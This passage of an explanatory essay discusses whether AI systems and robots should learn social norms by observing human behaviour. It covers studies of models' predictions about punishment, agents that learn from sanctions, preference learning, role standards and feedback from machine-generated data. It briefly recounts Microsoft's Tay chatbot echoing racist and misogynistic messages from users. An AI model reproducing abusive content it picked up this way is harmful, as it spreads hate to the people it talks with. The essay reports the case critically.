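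The reactions people expected depended heavily on the relationship. Doing nothing made up 22% of the expected reactions from family and close friends, 38% of those from acquaintances and 60% of those from strangers. Verbal or physical confrontation fell from 35% for family and close friends to 8% for strangers. People also expected a fair amount of gossip, although they did not think it right. Gossip rarely reaches the offender, so a newcomer who breaks a norm may not find out until after others know.

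Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, expected more punishment than people did. They predicted too much gossip and verbal confrontation, and the open-weight models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by as much as 66%. When asked how people should react, the models moved from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The closed models and one open-weight model moved towards "do nothing" for strangers, but the models as a group were least accurate for strangers.

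An illustration shows how this bias could mislead a learner. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that a group does or does not have a certain norm, and it sees people break the supposed norm in front of strangers who say nothing. If there is no norm, the strangers will always be silent. If there is one, they will be silent some of the time, and the robot's conclusion depends on how often it thinks that is:

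| Breaches that met with silence | Probability of no norm, if strangers ignore 60% of breaches | Probability of no norm, if the robot thinks they ignore 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 63% | 83% |
| **3** | 82% | 99% |
| **10** | 99% | Over 99.9% |

If people politely ignore three violations, a robot that overestimates how readily people punish will treat this as near proof that the behaviour is allowed. The same bias could also make the robot too cautious, because it would expect punishment for small mistakes. Rai and colleagues measured only the models' predictions, so their study does not show which effect would be stronger in practice.

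The study compared the models' answers with people's expectations, not with what people actually do. Rai and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how much others punish. If so, the models are even further from reality than the comparison suggests. But people judged only 78% of the situations socially inappropriate, so they may have expected inaction in some cases because there was nothing to punish. The study covered only American norms, and the researchers did not test whether rewording the questions would change the models' answers.

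### Learning from sanctions

The main alternative to copying what people do is to learn what they disapprove of. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built simulated agents that do this. Each record describes an occasion on which one agent could have punished another. It contains who could have punished whom, the situation *c*, and a number *z*, which is 1 if the agent punished and 0 if it did not. A classifier Ψ learns to predict the chance of punishment by minimising the average of

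−*z* log Ψ(*c*) − (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*)).

Occasions without punishment are as important as those with it. In the example of the 100 dinners, they let the classifier learn that accepting food at once brings disapproval in four cases out of five and skipping coffee in none. A record of the disapproval alone would not show how often the same behaviour went unpunished.

Sanctions can be rare even when a norm is real. Suppose only two of the five guests who accepted at once had met with disapproval. The classifier would estimate a 40% chance of disapproval, and a rule that counted only chances above 50% would miss the norm. Vinitsky and colleagues give the punished and unpunished cases equal total weight in training. Both punished guests had accepted at once, but only three of the 98 unpunished guests had, so the weighted estimate is 1/(1 + 3/98), or 97%.

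To encourage enforcement, each agent also earns a small bonus for punishing behaviour that its learned classifier marks as disapproved, and loses points for punishing anything else. Being punished lowers an agent's reward, so the agents also learn to avoid disapproved behaviour.

The researchers tested this in a game where agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting mostly one. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. Agents turn the colour of the berry they last planted and may turn grey after eating, so others can see who is working and who is not. With the classifiers, groups were more likely to settle on a single colour, and they earned more in total. But some settled on blue, which none of the agents preferred, because the method strengthened whatever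 pattern of punishment arose first.

The agents here created their own norms, so the experiment does not show how well a newcomer would learn those of an existing group. In the main experiments, every agent also had access to every sanction in the game. In a second game, where agents had to clean up pollution, those that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves still did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than those with the full record.

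The method also had trouble with rules that nobody breaks. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifier keep learning throughout training, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. They suggest that once the agents stopped misbehaving, the classifier had no new examples of misbehaviour and lost the ability to recognise it, although they could not confirm this. They solved the problem by freezing the classifier after a fixed time, but that would not work well for a machine living among people, whose norms change.

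Every agent started with the information that a zap from another agent's beam counts as a sanction, even though agents also zapped one another to get at the berries. Human sanctions are harder to identify. Vinitsky and colleagues propose a shared database in which cars could record when drivers honk at one another, and when they could have honked but didn't, to help self-driving cars adapt to local customs. Cars can detect a honk, though it can be a warning instead of a reproach. Such a database could not record subtler sanctions, such as a host quietly no longer inviting a guest.

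## Should a machine do what people are observed to do?

A machine that could predict every sanction in a town could also predict what its residents do and disapprove of. These predictions alone would not justify behaving as the residents do, because groups also practise and enforce customs that harm people.

### From what people do to what is right

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue that a machine cannot learn ethics from observation alone. They say that premises that only describe the world cannot validly support a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. If most people in a town lie, for example, it does not follow that lying is right. They call this kind of inference the naturalistic fallacy, and acknowledge that philosophers disagree about how widely the objection applies.

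Kim, Donaldson and Hooker give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn conversation from the people it talked to. Some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. Their earlier paper, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), adds a case from recruitment. Amazon spent four years on a system for reviewing job applications, then stopped in 2018 after realising that the data came mostly from men and had biased the system towards them.

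A designer could make the argument valid by adding a premise such as "machines ought to reflect observed human values". Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, reject this premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery. Designers could remove such behaviour from the data, but they would be using their own principles to decide what to remove, and would have to state and justify those principles.

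This is a strong objection to copying everything people do. It does less damage to learning conventions, because the missing premise is easy to supply:

1. Drivers ought not to endanger people when an equally good alternative is safe.
2. Drivers here keep right, so keeping left would endanger people, and keeping right is just as good.
3. Drivers here ought to keep right.

Observation shows a machine only what people do. That is enough for choosing which side of the road to drive on, because neither side is better in itself. The same reasoning does not justify cheating, which harms people however common it is.

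The same records can contain both conventions and nuisances. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by observing pedestrians. They suggest that on a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people and become a "demon wheelchair". A behavioural clone would learn both the convention of keeping right and the nuisance of jostling, because pedestrians often do both.

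### Predicting preferences instead of copying conduct

Stuart Russell's proposal avoids part of this objection, because his machine observes people's choices to learn what they want, not to act like them.

*Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of part of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, describes an assistant robot that observes whether its owner prefers window or aisle seats on aeroplanes. If the owner liked the window, Russell's robot would book a window seat for the owner rather than imitate the owner by sitting there itself. The technical version of this idea is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the person and the machine both know that the machine is trying to learn and pursue the person's objective, and success depends on how well the two do together.

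*Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, a question on an online forum, objects that a machine that learned from our behaviour would learn to lie, steal and cheat. This need not happen if the machine infers what people want instead of copying what they do. A robot that saw a man steal a wallet could conclude that he wanted money without concluding that it should steal. But whether it would help him depends on whose preferences it serves, and a robot that served only the thief might have a reason to keep watch for him.

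A robot that served everyone would have to weigh their preferences against each other. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes a passage which concedes that robots must mediate between conflicting preferences, a problem that philosophers and social scientists have struggled with for millennia. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss the usual formula for doing this:

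*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *wₙUₙ*(*x*),

where *Uᵢ*(*x*) measures how much person *i* wants outcome *x*, and *wᵢ* is the weight the machine gives that person. The economist John Harsanyi proved that a machine must use a formula of this kind under certain assumptions. The machine and all the people must satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, the people must share the same beliefs, and the machine must prefer whatever they all prefer.

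People's behaviour is evidence about each *Uᵢ*, but it does not show what the weights should be. Harsanyi gave a moral argument for equal weights, based on what someone would choose without knowing which person they would turn out to be. Russell's approach therefore meets the logical objection by including the moral premise that the machine should satisfy human preferences. The dispute is then about whether that premise is acceptable.

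The case for copying what people do is least convincing when their preferences are harmful. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) warns that systems that learn from human decisions could reproduce racism and sexism. If most people in a town would rather not sit next to members of a minority, the formula counts that preference like any other.

Conventions also reduce the difference between predicting people's preferences and adopting their behaviour, because a machine may have to follow the convention itself. A self-driving car, for example, has to drive on one side of the road. A car built on Russell's proposal would keep right, as local drivers do, because the people around it prefer not to crash. Unlike a car that only imitates drivers, it could stop following a custom that no longer gave people what they wanted.

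### A common habit that breaks the law

Suppose the law requires drivers to stop completely at a stop sign, but 80 out of 100 drivers in a town only slow down when the road looks clear (a rolling stop). In that situation, a behavioural clone trained on these drivers would roll through about 80% of the time, and a car that always took the most common action would do so every time.

The habit of rolling through stops is partly a convention. A driver who expects the car in front to roll may follow too closely to stop if it halts, so doing what other drivers do provides some safety. But the people most at risk are pedestrians, who are not among the drivers recorded. Lewis's definition of a convention requires everyone involved to want the others to conform, and pedestrians would presumably prefer cars to stop.

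Suppose a rolling stop saves three seconds and adds a one in ten million chance of seriously injuring someone. Ten million rolling stops would save 30 million seconds, or nearly a year of waiting, and seriously injure one person on average. A car designed only to save its passengers time would roll through. If its designers wanted to give everyone's interests equal weight, they would have to compare a serious injury with three seconds for each of ten million passengers.

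Drivers' behaviour is some evidence of how they make that comparison. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* finds that decisions made under uncertainty can reveal more about preferences than obvious ones. A driver who rolls across a junction where a hedge hides the pavement reveals more about how much she cares about pedestrians than one who can see that the junction is empty. Even a perfect measurement of the risk drivers are willing to impose would not show how much risk pedestrians should have to accept.

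The number of cars matters too. A person who makes 2,000 such stops a year would expect to injure someone once in 5,000 years, and might reasonably think the habit harmless. A company whose 50,000 cars each did the same would expect ten injuries a year. The risk at each stop is identical, but the company makes one decision for all its cars and can foresee the total.

These figures are a good reason to make the car stop. It should still learn that other drivers have this habit, so that it can brake early and gently when someone is close behind, and expect cars on the side roads to keep moving.

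A car with sensors on every side may be able to roll through more safely than a person can, but a pedestrian cannot tell from the pavement whether the car has seen her. If such cars are safer, that is a better reason to change the law than to let a company decide that the law does not apply to its cars.

### Standards for a machine's role

Records of human behaviour show how people act in human roles, but people may want a machine to act differently. Kim and colleagues cite 2015 research by Malle and four co-authors in which people applied different moral norms to robots and humans. They point out that this could change what a machine ought to do, because people may have different implied agreements with machines than with each other. If pedestrians rely on self-driving cars to be especially cautious, a car that drives like an average person may endanger them.

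Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning machines with the standards appropriate to their social roles instead of with anyone's preferences. They argue that companies already do this to some extent. People who rate a chatbot's replies during training usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally enjoy it, so their ratings are evidence about a standard.

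What people do or say they want can differ from what a machine should do. In one example, researchers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that could write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. That does not settle whether the model should write them, because the question leaves out the law and the interests of the copyright holders.

A system with a narrow task would follow the standards for that task. A general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe roughly as follows:

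- It does not claim to be certain what the user wants, or assume that a preference in one setting holds in another.
- When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options and leaves the decision to them.
- It respects the user's values and lets them develop without manipulating them.
- It respects other people, and may refuse a request to harm them.

For a robot waiter, the standard might be that hungry guests get enough to eat and nobody feels pressured to eat. That could hold in every household, but how often the robot must offer food to meet it would still depend on local custom. Roles also vary between cultures, and people may disagree about whether a good waiter chats with guests or a good assistant contradicts the boss. A machine that follows a role standard therefore still needs data.

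Who should set a machine's standards is also an open question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, though they present this as part of a research agenda and don't claim to have a decisive argument for it. They warn that simple majorities can go wrong, for example if most raters miss an antisemitic trope. One remedy is to choose raters from the people most at risk of harm, and another is to give all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. For the rolling stop, that could mean asking pedestrians who can't move out of a car's way quickly.

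Bravansky and colleagues argue for asking which values matter in each use of AI. They cite studies that found sharp differences between countries in attitudes to military AI, and unexpected trust in medical AI among some marginalised communities. A general survey of a country's values would be unlikely to reveal either finding.

A Persian speaker who receives a compliment may play it down as part of taarof, a form of Persian etiquette, but Persian-speaking users may not want a chatbot to do the same. Designers cannot learn this from conversations between people, so they have to ask users or test both kinds of reply.

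Bravansky and colleagues' own experiment with GPT-4o gives this argument only limited support. They scored how closely its answers to 72 survey questions matched those of people in the United States, China, Japan and India. The scores were 0.58–0.66 when the model gave only the number of an answer, 0.63–0.71 when it reasoned first, and 0.62–0.70 when it wrote longer pieces such as editorials. Within each country, the margins of error for the three formats overlapped. The experiment varied only the form of the task, so it did not test whether a system would suit its users better if designers consulted them before building it.

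### Customs that shape what people want

A custom can influence people's preferences as well as their conduct. Suppose that in some households the women eat only after the men have finished, and refuse food offered earlier. One woman likes the arrangement. Another would rather eat with everyone else but fears her relatives' disapproval. A third used to object, but has lived with the custom so long that she no longer wants anything different.

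A robot waiter would see three identical refusals. With more observation, it might discover that the second woman eats earlier when her relatives are away. Russell's approach could then help her, because her behaviour at the table does not reflect what she wants. The approach would not distinguish the third woman from the first, since both now prefer to wait.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss this problem as one of preference change. Machines could try to satisfy the preferences people would have if they knew more and had thought longer. They consider this a partial solution because it works only when people change their minds by learning something. The third woman's preferences changed because she adapted to her circumstances, so neither her old wishes nor her new ones are clearly better informed. Choosing between them requires judging whether the custom is a fair influence on her.

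### When the machine's conduct enters the data

Customs also change, and a machine that learns from old records may preserve a custom that people are abandoning. The problem worsens when the machine's own behaviour enters the records.

Suppose everyone in a town follows an old custom, and each year a tenth of the people who still follow it give it up. Machines copy the mix of behaviour in the previous year's records. If machines produce a share *m* of all records, the share that show the old custom in year *t* is

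*dₜ* = (1 − *m*)*xₜ* + *m dₜ*₋₁,

where *xₜ* is the share of people who still follow it. Starting from 100%, this gives:

| | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| **People who follow the old custom** | 59% | 35% |
| **Records that show it, if machines produce half** | 66% | 39% |
| **Records that show it, if machines produce 90%** | 89% | 70% |

When machines produce half the records, the data lag about a year behind what people do. When machines produce 90% of the records, the old custom looks twice as common as it really is after ten years.

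If people learn from machines as well as from each other, a minority custom can disappear. Suppose 60% of people in a town follow one custom and 40% another. Machines account for half of all behaviour there and always follow the majority. Each year, people adopt the two customs in the proportions they saw the year before. The share of people following the minority custom falls from 40% to 20% after one year, 10% after two and 5% after three. If the machines followed the two customs in the same proportions as people, the share would stay at 40%.

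Machines can also hold back a change that people want. Suppose people are willing to switch to a new custom once it makes up a quarter of the behaviour around them. Without machines, a quarter of people have to switch before the rest will follow, but that share rises to about 42% if machines account for 40% of behaviour and stick to the old custom.

These examples show how the feedback could work, but they don't measure its strength, which depends on how readily people copy machines. Bravansky and colleagues cite work suggesting that AI systems may alter the values of people who use them and influence wider cultural trends. The language models in the test of 90 societies represented societies as more alike than they are, so any influence the models have could reduce real differences.

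A machine could also weaken a convention by overusing it. Kim and colleagues discuss software that switches on an ambulance's siren whenever this would shorten the journey. Sirens work because drivers expect ambulances to use them only in emergencies. If every ambulance used its siren on every trip, drivers might start to ignore the sirens.

Some of this is easy to prevent. A car company knows which records came from its own cars and can leave them out, and it can give recent records more weight. Machine-written text is harder to identify, and no filter can remove the behaviour of people who have already copied a machine. Better data would also not settle which side a machine should take while a group is divided over a custom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that avoiding manipulation would require distinguishing legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones, and that nobody has an obvious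 way to do this.

### Using principles for limits and data for details

Several researchers have proposed hybrids in which principles limit what a machine may do and data about people guide its choices within those limits. In the simplest version, designers write explicit rules, and the machine chooses the most common local behaviour that those rules permit.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz propose using ethical rules to constrain inverse reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues worry about what the machine learns within those constraints. If it learns norms, it is still deriving what ought to be done from what people do, and if it learns only facts, it cannot work out what to do from those facts alone. This worry seems minor for arbitrary conventions. If the ethical rules permit driving on either side of the road, the fact that everyone else drives on the right is a good enough reason to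 do the same.

In Kim and colleagues' own proposal, observation never supplies a norm. It only checks facts that the principles make relevant:

1. The designer states an action together with the reasons for it.
2. Three principles turn this into conditions that must be true if the action is ethical.
3. Surveys or machine learning provide evidence about whether the conditions are true.

The first principle, generalisation, is that people must be able to believe their reasons for acting would still hold if everyone with the same reasons did the same. For example, a thief takes a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would tighten their security and he could no longer get away with it, so the theft fails the test. A researcher could check the prediction about security by asking shop owners how they would respond to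 such widespread theft.

The second principle requires the action to produce at least as much total welfare as any other ethical action available. The third forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their consent.

Kim and colleagues apply these tests to a real difference in driving customs. In some places, drivers consider it wrong to pull out from a side street without waiting for a gap, while in others, drivers on the main road expect it and make room. Suppose that not waiting gains 1 point in saved time and a crash loses 1,000. If nobody expects the manoeuvre and one attempt in 100 ends in a crash, the average result is 1 − 10 = −9. If drivers make room and only one attempt in 10,000 ends in a crash, it is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Under the same principle, the car should wait in the first place and may pull out in the second. Kim and colleagues add that where the practice is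 standard, drivers may implicitly consent to it by using the road.

The simplest hybrid, in which designers fix the limits first and add local data later, does not always work. In this example, whether pulling out is permissible depends on what local drivers expect. If designers made "always wait for a gap" a universal rule, a car might never get out of a side street in a city where drivers leave no gaps.

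Kim and colleagues' method also has limitations. The part of the system that makes ethical decisions must consist of explicit rules, and for many conventions nobody can state the rule. Kim and colleagues mention ways to extract approximate rules from learned systems, but mostly leave the engineering aside. They do not try to defend their choice of principles in detail.

The test for autonomy can fail to account for how likely a harm is. In one example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely. Braking passes the test because the driver can believe that the car behind might avoid a collision, even if this is improbable. Failing to brake does not pass because it is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. Most people would agree that the driver should brake, but the test would give the same result even if braking were very likely to kill several people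 in the car behind.

Other researchers base the limits on what people can agree on. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true moral principles.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes using a language model to combine several people's stated reasons for their preferences into one general principle. The model is instructed to leave out details of the context. This could make the principle easier to apply elsewhere, but conventions depend on those details. Suppose one person says guests should refuse food at first because accepting at once looks greedy, and another says they should accept because refusing looks cold. The principle "respond considerately to offers" would fit both reasons, but a guest couldn't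 use it to decide whether to accept.

The proposals differ in where they get the limits and in what they take from people:

| Proposal | Source of the limits | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| **Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz** | Explicit legal and ethical rules | Behaviour to learn from within the rules |
| **Kim and colleagues** | Three principles based on the logic of action | Facts that decide whether an action passes |
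| **Zhi-Xuan and colleagues** | Standards for the machine's role | Agreement on the standards, and judgements about what meets them |
| **Gabriel** | Fair principles that people can endorse despite moral disagreement | Instructions, preferences, interests and values, which the principles combine |
| ***Beyond Preferences*** | General principles that a language model summarises | Reasons for their preferences |

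### When a custom conflicts with a limit

Many designers would want honesty to limit what a machine copies from people. Kim and colleagues contrast a machine that is always honest, apart from recognised exceptions, with one that is only as honest as the average person. A hungry guest who says "no, thank you" appears to break the stricter rule. But if the host knows the custom, the refusal deceives nobody, so an honest machine could follow the custom too. The same words would mislead a host from a household where "no" means no. A sensible rule against deception therefore has to depend on what the listener will understand, and the machine needs local knowledge to apply it.

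The household where women eat last presents a harder conflict. A robot that served everyone in the customary order would help maintain the custom. If it insisted on serving the women first, their relatives might blame them. It could reduce that risk by putting the food within everyone's reach or asking each person privately when they would like to eat, but the conflict would remain. A household vote would not settle it either if most of the voters benefited from the custom. Kim and colleagues give the example of Pennsylvania legislators, who voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny black men the right to vote.

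Designers can also mistake their own conventions for universal principles. Someone raised in a household where people mean their first "no" might decide that a robot must never repeat an offer after a refusal, because people have a right to refuse. That right may well be universal, but how many times people say "no" before they mean it varies between cultures.
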